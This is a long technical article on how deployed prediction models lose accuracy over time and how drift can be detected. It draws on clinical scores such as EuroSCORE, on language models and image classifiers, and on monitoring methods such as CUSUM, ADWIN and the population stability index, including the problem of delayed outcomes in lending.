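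The two comparisons are useful to different people. A doctor who relies on a prediction cares about the error, whatever its cause. The model's owner wants to know how much of the error a newer model would avoid, and the 91% figure is of little use for estimating that.

Some of the errors also rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, even in airport and clinic data with no visible seasons. Part of this could come from using relative error. If squared errors are twice as large in winter as in summer, a model tested half a year after training has a relative error of either 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25 even if the model hasn't aged. The training data also matters, since a neural network trained on three months of Basel weather had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year, presumably because its training data left out the other seasons.

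A model that nobody updates is a fixed rule, so its expected error can change only if the joint distribution of features and outcomes changes. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is separate from drift and that its true causes lie in the models and not in the data. Their experiment does show that a change in this distribution can be invisible in a plot of the outcome, and that it can badly reduce one model's accuracy without reducing another's.

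### Kidney injury and heart surgery

Medical researchers have followed some models for a decade or more. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that every such model has an expiration date, usually an implicit one, and summarize two long studies.

In one study, Davis and colleagues built several models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using data from patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003. They used methods ranging from logistic regression to neural networks and tested the models on admissions up to 2012. The models' AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, meaning they ranked patients by risk about as well at the end as at the start, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk. The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, even though patients were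 getting older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

The other study covers EuroSCORE, which surgeons use to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. The study used data from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| | Start of study (2001) | End of study (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
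| Predicted deaths per actual death | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The predictions rose because surgeons were operating on older patients, more of whom had recently had a heart attack. If the risk for each kind of patient had stayed the same, actual mortality would also have risen by about a third, to roughly 5.6%. Instead it fell to 2.8%, so a patient was about half as likely to die as one with the same characteristics ten years earlier. Better surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare are the obvious explanation. Some of the gap may also come from hospitals recording milder cases of risk factors that they used to ignore, which raises predicted risks.

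EuroSCORE's AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Better care lowers the risk of most patients, so it changes the probabilities much more than how patients rank by risk. Van Amsterdam's rule is that a change in the mix of patients leaves a prognostic model calibrated, so the growing calibration error suggests real concept drift.

The errors would mislead anyone who used the score to judge hospitals. In 2011, a hospital with typical patients and 5% mortality would have had almost twice the average death rate, but its mortality would still have been well below what EuroSCORE predicted.

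EuroSCORE was already old when the study began. Its developers used 19,030 patients from a three-month period in late 1995, according to Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models”*. After about five years, the score predicted 37% more deaths than occurred, although some of that gap may have existed from the start because the original patients came from eight countries.

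A new version, EuroSCORE II, appeared in 2011. Dong and colleagues compared it with five models of their own, which they trained on British heart operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested on those from 2017 to 2019. According to a peer reviewer's summary, all the models declined over time and EuroSCORE II dropped significantly. How much this mattered to patients is hard to tell, because the main measure is the geometric mean of five metrics, including AUROC, calibration error and a measure of clinical benefit. The reviewer objected that such an average has no clear meaning and questioned the clinical significance of the decline.

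As with the sepsis warnings, doctors who acted on these scores may have prevented some of the predicted deaths. Van Calster and colleagues describe this problem for prognostic models in general.

### A change in level or a change in weights

Overestimated risks can have two causes that call for different repairs. Many clinical models have the form

log odds of death = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's are the patient's features. If only b₀ has changed, every patient's odds are wrong by the same factor. The ranking is still right, and changing one number fixes the model. If b₁ and b₂ have changed, the model gives the wrong weight to age or to sepsis, and it also ranks patients wrongly.

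In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model fitted to earlier intensive care admissions predicted deaths among later ones. They used data on 25,344 admissions to 34 units in and around Silesia, in southern Poland, from September 2010 to January 2020, and divided the admissions by date into five equal groups. They fitted a model with 37 characteristics to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on.

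Each test fitted a line relating actual outcomes to the predicted log odds. A slope of 1 means the weights are still about the right size, and an intercept of 0 means the overall level of predicted risk is right. The slopes were between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last group, however, the intercept was −0.204, which means patients with a predicted risk of 50% had a true risk of about 45%. The model predicted that 44.4% of the whole group would die, and 40.5% did.

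A slope near 1 is not conclusive, because some weights could have grown while others shrank. The AUROC is better evidence. On the four unseen groups it was 0.759, 0.752, 0.781 and 0.795. A version fitted to all the data scored 0.767, 0.756, 0.787 and 0.799 on the same groups, so even having the future data in advance would have raised the AUROC by less than 0.01 in each group.

The result is surprising because many individual risk factors did change. Liberski and colleagues tested 48 characteristics one at a time, and the link with death varied over the years for 22 of them. Patients with high blood pressure had 15% lower odds of dying than other patients in the first group, but higher odds from the second group onward. Liberski and colleagues consider it implausible that the disease itself changed so much. The share of patients with recorded high blood pressure rose from 37.5% to 61.1%,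 so the diagnosis probably came to cover a different set of people.

After adjustment for the hospital and the patients' other characteristics, only six of the 22, including high blood pressure, still showed a change. So the meaning of individual features can shift quite a lot without much harm to a model that combines dozens of them.

The Polish models were never very old, though. The last group covers just over three years, so the test cannot rule out larger changes in the weights after ten years. The number of units contributing data also fell from 29 in the first group to 15 in the last, so some of the drop in mortality may reflect which hospitals remained.

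### American health records

Ji and colleagues used claims data to test how often models lose accuracy after a single year. For 242 outcomes, such as a diagnosis of diabetes or an abnormal blood test, they checked whether a model trained on the previous year's data ranked patients worse than a new one. They found a significant loss of more than 0.01 in AUROC in 98 of 1,010 combinations of outcome and year (9.7%). Of these 98, 62 were in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted routine care. Each outcome can appear only once per year, so at least 768 combinations date from before 2020, and fewer than 5% of those showed such a loss.

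Of the 36 losses before 2020, 32 involved laboratory tests, and some had nothing to do with patients' health. In 2018, for example, many laboratories switched to a new formula for kidney function and recorded the result under a different name. Models that predicted a low result under the old name seemed to fail. When Ji and colleagues merged the names into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models did equally well in 2018, with an AUROC of about 0.91.

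Real concept drift also occurred in ordinary years. In 2016, the share of patients who needed nursing care within three months of leaving a nursing facility rose from 16% to 55%. In 2019, the share of heart-failure patients who received an inpatient consultation fell from 7.5% to 1.8%.

These figures may understate the problem, because Ji and colleagues measured only how well the models ranked patients by risk. A model that ranked patients correctly but predicted far too many deaths, as EuroSCORE did, would still have scored well.

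They also report that in 93.0% of the combinations, at least some group of patients was affected. They found these groups by searching for patients on whom the old model did worse, which helps explain why the figure is so much higher than 9.7%. They also used the patients' actual outcomes to define the groups, so a doctor couldn't tell in advance who belonged to one. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a stable average as proof that a model works for everyone.

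In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023), Zhou, Chen and Lipton trained a model at each point in time on the data up to then and tested it on all later years. AUROC stayed fairly stable for models of deaths in intensive care (2009 to 2020), deaths among liver-transplant candidates (2005 to 2017) and findings on chest X-rays (2010 to 2018). Dates in the intensive care and X-ray data are accurate only to within three years, which may hide short dips. The paper did not report calibration.

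Their models of cancer survival were less stable. They used data from an American cancer registry that added fields on the extent of the disease in 1988 and removed them in 2003. The fields improved predictions a lot, but models that relied on them suddenly got worse when the registry removed them. How long a model lasted therefore depended on the date of the change rather than the model's age. A model trained on data from 1989 to 1992 could have worked for about a decade, while one trained on data from 1999 to 2002 would have failed almost at once. Models whose training data went back before 1988 did better, probably because they had also learned to predict survival without those fields.

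Zhou and colleagues found that simple models often stayed accurate longer than complicated ones. When they split the cancer data at random, neural networks had a slightly higher AUROC than logistic regression. When they tested the models on data from later years, logistic regression overtook the neural networks after about four years for lung cancer, five for colon cancer and thirty for breast cancer.

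### Photographs, reviews and research papers

*Drift Happens* examines the same trade-off outside medicine. In one test, models distinguish young men from young women in 37,921 portraits of American high-school students taken from 1905 to 2013. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, were about 92.8% accurate on portraits from the period they were trained on and about 79% accurate on later ones. The accuracy of a small network with no built-in information about where things are in an image fell only from 69.3% to about 62%.

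Measured in percentage points, the most accurate models lost accuracy fastest, which the paper attributes to their reliance on details, such as hairstyles, that go out of fashion. But guessing is right half the time, and the convolutional network lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, while the small network lost slightly more than a third. On average over the later years, the convolutional network was still more accurate than the small network had been when new. The gap between them closed only for the most distant years, when every model was close to guessing.

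A similar thing happened with models that predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. The error of recurrent networks, which process a review word by word, rose by up to 0.128, to about 0.82. The error of a simpler network that ignores word order rose less, but its average on later reviews was slightly higher, at 0.84 or 0.85. So someone who plans to use a model for a few years should probably not choose a worse one just because its error grows more slowly.

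*Drift Happens* also tests frozen encoders, which are large networks already trained on other images or text. Their weights stay fixed while the researchers train a small classifier on top. On the portraits, the encoders lost 7.9 to 10.4 points, less than the convolutional networks. How much accuracy an encoder loses depends on the task. DeBERTa-v3 lost less than any other model on the Amazon reviews, but it was one of the two models that lost the most when sorting research papers into seven subjects.

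For most models in that last test, average AUROC between 2000 and 2025 was only 2.7 to 3.4 points lower on later papers than the 97% to 98% they reached on papers from the training period. The drop was small partly because all the text models used an encoder trained on text up to about 2019. Even in a simulated 2005, the encoder had already been trained on words that scientists would only start using years later, an advantage that a real model from 2005 would not have had. The size of the drop also depends on the task. *Drift Happens* cites an earlier benchmark, Wild-Time, that reports a loss of roughly 20% on a related task with papers from the same archive.

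### Language models

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it, so it too can become outdated as people write about new events. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, measured this with Google's T5 language models and a collection of news articles. They trained one copy once, in January 2012, and updated another every month. On later news, the old copy's perplexity was about 30% higher. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 10 corresponds to guessing among ten equally likely words, and a 30% increase would raise that to 13.

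Both copies were tested on the same articles, so the gap can't be due to some months being harder to predict. But the updated copy was also trained on more articles in total, so some of its advantage may come from the amount of data rather than its recency.

Madaan and colleagues then tried to make models that would work well on future data. They tried averaging the weights of past versions, extending the recent trend in the weights, and multiplying all the latest weights by a number below 1 in the hope of making the model less confident. None of these methods consistently did better than the latest version. When the researchers used future data to find the best step along the recent trend, it was sometimes a step backwards. The weights are therefore little help in predicting how the data will change, although the speed of the decay might still be predictable.

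The models in these experiments had 70 million to 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Madaan and colleagues write that the problem affects even GPT-4 and Gemini, but they did not test either, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about the size of the problem in today's large models. Perplexity on fresh news is also a demanding test, and a model that does worse on it because it doesn't know who won last month's election may still summarize a contract as well as before.

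### Decay by domain

The table's rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other. The table excludes the effects of the pandemic where the data allows.

| Model | Period or age | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic and weather forecasts, best cases | Several years | Error almost unchanged |
| Liver-transplant, intensive care and chest X-ray models, US | 8 to 12 years of data | Ranking fairly stable |
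| Health-insurance outcomes before 2020 | 1 year | Ranking noticeably worse in fewer than 5% of tests |
| Subjects of research papers | Up to 25 years | AUROC down 2.7 to 7.3 points |
| Intensive care deaths, Silesia | Up to about 3 years | Ranking stable; 44.4% predicted to die, 40.5% died |
| Kidney injury, US veterans | 9 years | Ranking stable; risk increasingly overestimated |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | Up to 9 years | Squared error up by roughly 5% to 18% |
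| News language models | Months to years | Perplexity about 30% higher than with monthly updates |
| School portraits | Decades | Accuracy down 7 to 14 points |
| Heart-surgery deaths (EuroSCORE) | About 5 to 15 years | Ranking stable; predicted deaths rose from 1.4 to 2.7 times actual deaths |
| Cancer survival, US | Any age in 2003 | Sudden drop when the registry removed fields |
| Neural network on one of the 32 datasets | About 1 year | Sudden rise in error after a year of good results |

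Most of these models are reconstructions that researchers built because they had long, tidy records. EuroSCORE is the main example of a model that people used in practice, and it has one of the worst results. One case is not enough to show that deployed models lose accuracy faster, but it would be unwise to assume that they stay as accurate as the reconstructions.

No single expiry date would suit all these models. A two-year limit would have required hospitals to retest or replace transplant models that ranked patients well for a decade, while the neural network in the last row would have failed before the limit. Setting a separate limit for each industry would not solve this, because that neural network used the same data as the ridge regression that stayed accurate.

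How long a model should stay in use also depends on what people use it for. In 2011, a surgeon could still have used EuroSCORE to decide which of two patients was at greater risk, but would have needed a newer model several years before that to tell a patient their actual chance of dying.

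## How drift is detected, with and without known outcomes

Heart surgeons know within weeks whether a patient has survived. If British hospitals had compared predicted with actual deaths every few months, they could have noticed years before 2011 that EuroSCORE was overestimating risk. Monitoring means repeating such checks, with a rule for when to raise an alarm. The rule has to distinguish real changes from random variation, because even a stable model makes more errors in some weeks than in others. Monitoring is harder for lenders, who may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower repays. Until then they can check only the applications and the model's predictions, and some of the most harmful changes don't affect either of these.

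### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, describe a simple rule for models whose true outcomes arrive soon after each prediction:

1. After i cases, compute the share of errors so far, p, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. Remember the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, and call them p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2 s_min, issue a warning and start storing the new cases.
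4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3 s_min, raise the alarm and train a new model on the stored cases. If p + s falls back first, treat the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% after 1,000 cases, its lowest so far. The standard error is 0.95 percentage points, so the warning level is 11.9% and the alarm level is 12.8%. If the model then starts getting 15% of cases wrong, its overall error rate plus the standard error will, on average, reach the warning level after about 250 more cases and the alarm level after about 700. A new model trained on the cases between the warning and the alarm would have about 450 to learn from, which may be too few for a complicated model.

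Because the rule adds s to the current error rate before comparing it with the warning and alarm levels, the error rate has to rise by only about one standard error for a warning and two for an alarm, rather than two and three. The rule can also raise a false alarm at the start. A model with an error rate of 10% has a 4% chance of getting its first 30 cases right. Both levels would then be zero, and the rule as written would raise an alarm at once.

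Gama and colleagues tested the method on eight artificial datasets in which the correct answers changed at known points. In several of them, every answer was reversed. In one test, a neural network's final error rate was 1.9% with the method and 48.9% without it. The method helped the perceptron, the simplest of the three models they tried, on only four of the eight datasets.

Another test used real data on whether electricity prices in New South Wales were rising or falling between 1996 and 1998. In predicting the last day, a decision tree trained on all earlier data had an error rate of 18.7%, compared with 12.5% for one trained on the latest year. The tree trained on the cases chosen by the method had an error rate of 10.4%, the same as the best result from an exhaustive search over starting dates. The method raised no alarm on census records from a single point in time, which had no drift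 to detect, but one such dataset is little evidence about how often false alarms occur.

### Adaptive windows

The Drift Detection Method averages errors over every case since the model started, so after a long period of good results, new errors raise the average slowly. If the change in the example came after 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, the alarm would take about 1,400 cases, twice as long. Averaging only the latest cases can shorten the delay, but someone must choose how many to include. A window of 100 cases reacts faster than one of 10,000, but its average is noisier.

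*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) lets the data determine the window's length. Its method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent cases and looks for a point that splits it into an older and a newer part whose averages differ by more than chance would explain. If it finds one, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on the rates of both false alarms and missed changes, which Gama and colleagues do not. The drawback is that ADWIN tries many cuts, so the guarantee requires strong evidence at each one.

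### Cumulative sums

Factories have long used control charts to detect when a machine starts producing faulty parts. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposes that hospitals use the same charts for their predictive models. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is the most useful for finding a small, lasting rise in errors.

To detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, the chart keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each error adds ln(0.15/0.10), or 0.41, because errors are more likely under the higher rate. Each correct prediction subtracts ln(0.90/0.85), or 0.057. Whenever the total would become negative, the chart resets it to zero so that thousands of old successes don't count against new errors. While the error rate is 10%, the total falls by 0.011 per case on average, so it stays near zero most of the time. Once the rate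 is 15%, the total rises by an average of 0.012 per case until it reaches a threshold and triggers the alarm.

The method requires an accurate figure for the old error rate and a guess about the new one. If the size of the change is unknown, Feng and colleagues suggest a generalized likelihood ratio test, which compares many possible changes and dates and finds the best fit. Seasons can also cause false alarms, so they recommend first modelling the expected seasonal pattern and then applying the chart to what remains.

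Analysts can't tell from a rise in errors alone which distribution changed, which also limits the Drift Detection Method. Feng and colleagues describe charts that compare the original model with one refitted to the data after a suspected change. The charts respond only to changes in P(y|x), so they can separate concept drift from a change in the mix of patients. They work for simple models such as logistic regression. For a neural network, analysts can apply them to a small recalibration model fitted to the network's output.

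### False alarms and delay

A low threshold catches changes early but causes more false alarms. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 how the two are related when false alarms are very rare. In the best case,

delay ≈ ln(T) / I

where T is the average number of cases between false alarms and I is the information that each case carries about the change. If the error rate rises from p to q,

I = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

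For a rise from 10% to 15%, I is 0.0122, which is also how much the CUSUM total climbs per case. With one false alarm per 10,000 cases, the delay is 9.21/0.0122, or about 750 labelled cases.

This rule of thumb overestimates the delay at such a moderate rate of false alarms. A closer approximation treats the CUSUM total as a random walk with tiny steps. With a threshold h, T is then about (eʰ − h − 1)/J and the delay is about (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ)/I, where J is the average fall in the total per case before the change.

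| Error rate rises from 10% to | Rule of thumb, one false alarm per 10,000 cases | Closer estimate, one per 10,000 | Closer estimate, one per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 17,000 cases | 2,300 cases | 9,800 cases |
| 15% | 750 cases | 300 cases | 680 cases |
| 20% | 210 cases | 110 cases | 210 cases |

Even the closer estimates are optimistic, because they assume that the analysts knew both error rates exactly. The delay depends much more on the size of the rise than on the rate of false alarms. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer roughly doubles the delay for a rise to 15%, but a rise to only 11% takes more than seven times as long to detect as a rise to 15%.

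A courier firm with 10,000 parcels a day could detect a rise in error to 15% within hours. A hospital that does 600 heart operations a year would need between six and fifteen months. The slow decay described in the previous section is even harder to detect, because the error may rise by only a fraction of a percentage point each month, and a small clinic might never see enough patients to detect it.

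### Alarms only for harmful changes

With enough data, a monitor can detect changes that are too small to matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should mean that the model has become worse by more than an amount its owner chose in advance. The owner sets a tolerance, such as five percentage points, and a maximum probability of ever raising a false alarm. From a test sample, the method calculates an upper bound U on the model's original error rate. After each new outcome it calculates a lower bound L on the average error rate since deployment, and it raises an alarm when

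L > U + tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor a model's errors using confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all times at once with the stated probability. An ordinary confidence bound with a 10% chance of being wrong has that chance at each check, and a monitor checks after every case. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated monitoring with ordinary bounds, the share of runs with at least one false alarm quickly exceeded 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks would fix this, but it would make the test slow to detect drift. The guarantee for confidence sequences covers any kind of shift, including slow drift, as long as the cases are independent and no single error can count for more than a fixed maximum.

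In one experiment, a network trained to read handwritten digits was tested on distorted images. Moving and slightly reshaping the digits looks harmless to a person, but it was the only distortion that consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of ten points. In another experiment, three levels of fog were added to photographs, and only the heaviest consistently did enough harm to warrant an alarm. A test for any change in the images could reasonably have flagged the lighter fog too.

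The guarantee makes the method slow to signal drift. With a test sample of 1,000 cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of five points, the monitor therefore raises an alarm only when there is convincing evidence of a rise of about 7.5 points. Averaging errors over the whole period since deployment also masks a recent rise. If a model has an error rate of 10% for 10,000 cases and 20% from then on, its average passes 15% only after another 10,000 cases.

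Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. False alarms are then at least 1/δ cases apart on average, where δ is each test's chance of ever raising a false alarm. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) develop another method for finding the change itself, with a shorter expected delay when the loss rises more. In 2025, Timans and colleagues published a test that tracks the current error rate instead of the average since deployment.

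### Stretching a few known outcomes

True outcomes are often expensive to obtain, for example when a specialist has to examine each scan. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to cases where only a few outcomes are known. It uses a second model to predict the rest and corrects those predictions with the known outcomes.

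Suppose a second model guesses the outcomes of 1,500 new cases, and its guesses imply that the deployed model has an error rate of 8%. On another 100 cases with known outcomes, the guesses imply 9%, but the real error rate is 12%. The guesses understate the error rate by three points on those 100 cases, so the method adds three points to the 8% and estimates 11% for all cases. The corrected estimate is right on average, however bad the second model is. Good guesses make it less noisy, which allows earlier alarms. The method also gives the guesses more or less weight depending on how well they have matched the known outcomes so far.

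Zhang and colleagues tested this on photographs with increasing amounts of noise. Each time step included one case with a known outcome and 15 without. The average error rate passed the tolerance at step 600. The alarm came at about step 800 with known outcomes alone and at about step 760 with the guesses added. In a test on a language model that answers exam questions, the error rate passed the tolerance at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 530 without the guesses and 500 with them. Better guesses brought the alarm sooner, on average at step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied them and at step 509 when a much smaller model did.

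The guesses cut the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second, a modest gain for 15 extra cases per step. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in their main tests, and a stricter limit would mean later alarms. The method still needs outcomes for some current cases, and those cases have to be a fair sample of all recent ones. A hospital can meet this condition by asking a radiologist to review randomly chosen scans.

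### Loans and label delay

A lender can't buy outcomes this way, because they haven't happened yet. Suppose it makes 1,000 loans a month and uses a model to predict which borrowers will default within a year. In January the economy worsens, and the default rate among the people it accepts rises from 10% to 15%. By the rule of thumb, 750 loans are enough to detect this, and the lender has made that many by late January. But it won't know all their outcomes until late January the next year. By then it will have made almost 13,000 loans using an outdated model.

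This label delay varies a lot between uses. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, gives days or weeks for card fraud, since customers have to notice and report a payment they didn't make, and months to years for insurance claims. In medicine, the outcomes for a model that predicts whether a patient will develop a second cancer may take many years to arrive. A model's use may also have altered the outcomes by the time they arrive, which matters most when someone retrains the model.

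During the delay, most firms compare new inputs or predictions with old ones.

### The population stability index

According to Solozobov, the most common measure in financial services is the population stability index (PSI). Analysts divide a feature or the model's score into bands and compare the share of cases in each band at training, e, with the share now, a:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

The sum runs over all bands. It is zero if nothing has moved and grows as the shares move apart. Here is an example with three bands of credit score:

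| Score band | Share at training | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.201 |

Many firms regard a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, so this one would barely count. Solozobov points out that the limit has no theoretical basis and no known error rate. It is also the same for any number of cases. With ten bands and a large training sample, weeks with only 50 applications would average a PSI of about 0.18 by chance alone. With 100,000 applications, a PSI of 0.01 could hardly be chance, but it would fall well below the limit.

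The index is a useful warning about the model only if a change in the mix of cases is likely to come with worse predictions. In the table, twice as many applicants now have low scores. If people in each band still repay as often as before, this is pure covariate shift, and the model's predictions are as good as they were. The lender may want to know that its applicants are riskier, but it has no reason to replace the model.

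### Two-sample tests at the Mayo Clinic

A two-sample test takes the number of cases into account. It estimates how often two samples of the same sizes, drawn from a single distribution, would differ at least as much as these do. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test adds up the share of cases in each sample from the lowest value to the highest and uses the largest gap between the two running totals. In the credit example this gap is 20 percentage points, because 40% of applicants now have low scores, up from 20%. For categorical features, analysts usually use a chi-square test. Both tests assume that the cases are independent, and neither measures whether the difference is harmful.

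In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues describe how the Mayo Clinic uses such tests on Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The model has 126 features and makes about 80,000 predictions a day. A web page compares the past two weeks of predictions and features with the training data. One of four team members checks the page on Mondays and Thursdays, which usually takes five to ten minutes.

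The team noticed that troponin blood tests, which help diagnose heart attacks, were gradually becoming rarer in the data. Doctors were still ordering them, but the laboratory had adopted a new code that the model didn't recognize. The team linked the new code to the old feature and didn't need to retrain the model. Most of the other faults in their log were technical too, such as server reboots and a database that was unavailable during its nightly update.

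The page also marks a feature in red if its history differs from the training data at the 5% significance level. About six of the 126 features would turn red by chance even if nothing had changed. With so many predictions, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. The team therefore also looks at the size of each difference and how much the model relies on the feature.

A high importance rank can be misleading. Feng and colleagues warn that the usual importance scores describe how much the existing model relies on a feature. If the average importance of blood pressure rises, for example, the patients' blood pressures have changed, but blood pressure may now predict the outcome less well.

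Some analysts prefer a distance on a fixed scale. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The library averages the two distributions, measures how far each is from the average, and takes the square root of the mean of the two results. In the credit example, the distance is 0.19. Where outcomes are available, the library also trains models on one period and tests them on others, because the distance alone doesn't measure whether predictions got worse.

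### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

A calibrated model's predicted probabilities provide an estimate of its accuracy before outcomes are known. Suppose 900 of 1,000 loan applicants have a predicted default risk of 5%, and the other 100 have a risk of 40%. The lender predicts repayment whenever the risk is below 50%, so it predicts that all 1,000 will repay. If the probabilities are right, this prediction will be correct for 95% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 91.5% overall. If the mix changes to 700 applicants at 5% and 300 at 40%, the estimated accuracy falls to 84.5%.

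Confidence-based performance estimation, which the company NannyML offers as open-source software, works on this principle. It is more useful than the PSI because it translates a change in the mix of cases into a change in accuracy. If the new applicants are easier to predict, the estimated accuracy rises and there is no alarm.

The method assumes that the model is still calibrated. As Solozobov notes, concept drift destroys calibration, and the method then usually overestimates the model's performance. Calibration was what deteriorated in the kidney-injury and heart-surgery models, so the method would have been least reliable for them.

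### Why some drift is invisible without outcomes

An example shows the limit of all these methods. A lender has two kinds of applicant, and its model correctly predicted last year that 5% of one kind and 20% of the other would default. This year the same number of each kind apply, but both kinds default twice as often.

| | Applicants with 5% predicted risk | Applicants with 20% predicted risk | Defaults |
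|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 500 | 500 | 25 + 100 = 125 |
| This year | 500 | 500 | 50 + 200 = 250 |

Before the defaults occur, the two years look identical. The PSI is zero, a two-sample test shows no difference, and the accuracy estimated from the model's confidence is 87.5% in both years. The actual accuracy was 87.5% last year but is 75% this year.

If the relationship between the features and defaults changes but P(x) stays the same, no algorithm can detect the change without outcomes. Any check without outcomes uses only the features and the predictions, which are themselves calculated from the features, so its results differ between the two years only by chance. Comparing the predictions of several models could reveal the change only if one of the models had learned from this year's defaults.

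Pure concept drift of this kind is an extreme case. The lockdowns of 2020 changed both the inputs and their relation to the outcome, so monitoring the inputs would have detected a change. Fraud is closer to the extreme, because criminals try to make their payments look like everyone else's. So is a recession that starts after a bank has approved its loans, because the applicants filled in their forms before it began.

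### How well the detectors do

Solozobov tested several of these checks on 590,540 online payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. He trained a logistic regression on the first 30 days and monitored it over the next five 30-day periods. The monitor calculated a number between 0 and 1 for how far the available evidence could be trusted. It used the model's uncertainty, the age and completeness of the known outcomes, and changes in the model's scores and in 52 features.

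He then made three altered versions of the data. In the first, he added noise to three features. In the second, he added noise and also changed some of the fraud labels. In the third, he left the features alone and relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate. He counted a change as detected if the score was at least 0.05 lower than for the same period of unaltered data.

| Alteration | Periods in which the monitor detected it |
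|---|---|
| Noise in three features | 5 of 5 |
| Noise and changed labels | 5 of 5 |
| Changed labels only | 0 of 5 |

The first row includes a harmless shift. In the first period, the noise lowered the monitor's score from 0.75 to 0.65, but the model's F1 score was 0.179, about the same as the 0.178 on the unaltered data. By the fifth period, the noise was much stronger and the F1 score was 0.123, compared with 0.142 on the unaltered data, so the later detections were somewhat useful. But the monitor's score had dropped sharply even when the noise did no harm, so changes in the features were a poor measure of how much the model's performance had declined.

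The perfect results in the first two rows are also easier to achieve than they sound, because Solozobov could compare each period with an unaltered copy of itself. A bank has no such copy and would have to use a fixed limit, and the score fell below the limit of 0.5 in the fourth period even on unaltered data. Solozobov does not consider this a false alarm, because the known outcomes were old and incomplete by then. That is a fair use of the score, but it means that a low value could result from either drift or the passage of time.

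The zero in the last row follows from the argument above, since the monitor received the same features and predictions. The damage in this test is less clear. The F1 score fell to 0.008 in the fifth period, about one seventeenth of its value on unaltered data. But the share of payments labelled as fraud also fell to about one seventeenth, from 3.4% to 0.2%. When frauds become rarer and the model flags as many payments as before, F1 falls roughly in proportion, so the model may have ranked the remaining frauds as well as before. The test is good evidence that the monitor cannot detect changed labels, but weak evidence about how much harm this causes.

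Harmful shifts can go undetected even when the inputs change. In their image test, Zhang and colleagues also tried a monitor published by Schirmer and colleagues in 2025 that uses no outcomes. It never raised an alarm in the period they studied, although the noise was visible in the images and the error rate had passed the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues note that such monitors need a lot of data and depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check.

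These results fit the view of Vela and colleagues that drift in the data does not predict whether a model will fail. No detector is best for every kind of drift. Solozobov cites a 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues, with over 2,700 experimental configurations, in which the ranking of detectors depended on the type and speed of the drift. The most convincing example of detection without known outcomes is the troponin code at the Mayo Clinic, where the fault was in the data feed. Input checks are easy to run and well suited to finding such faults, but a lender that relies on them alone could miss a doubling of its defaults.

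### Getting evidence sooner

Lenders can look for drift before the full outcome is known, because many borrowers who default miss a payment early on. Solozobov calls using such early results outcome-maturity modelling. Suppose a third of the borrowers who will default within a year miss a payment in the first three months. If the yearly default rate rises from 10% to 15%, the rate of early missed payments rises from 3.3% to 5%.

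The early signal gives less information per loan, 0.0038 instead of 0.0122, so by the rule of thumb the lender needs about 2,500 loans instead of 750. At 1,000 loans a month, it makes that many by the middle of March and has the early signal for all of them by the middle of June. Waiting for the full outcomes would have taken until the following January, seven months longer.

The saving depends on a third of defaulters continuing to miss an early payment. If borrowers start to fall behind later than they used to, the early figures will look reassuring while the risk rises. Lenders can check the share only against loans that are already a year old, and it is likely to change in a crisis. In 2020, for example, forbearance agreements could have caused a monitor based on early arrears to show an improvement while unemployment was rising.

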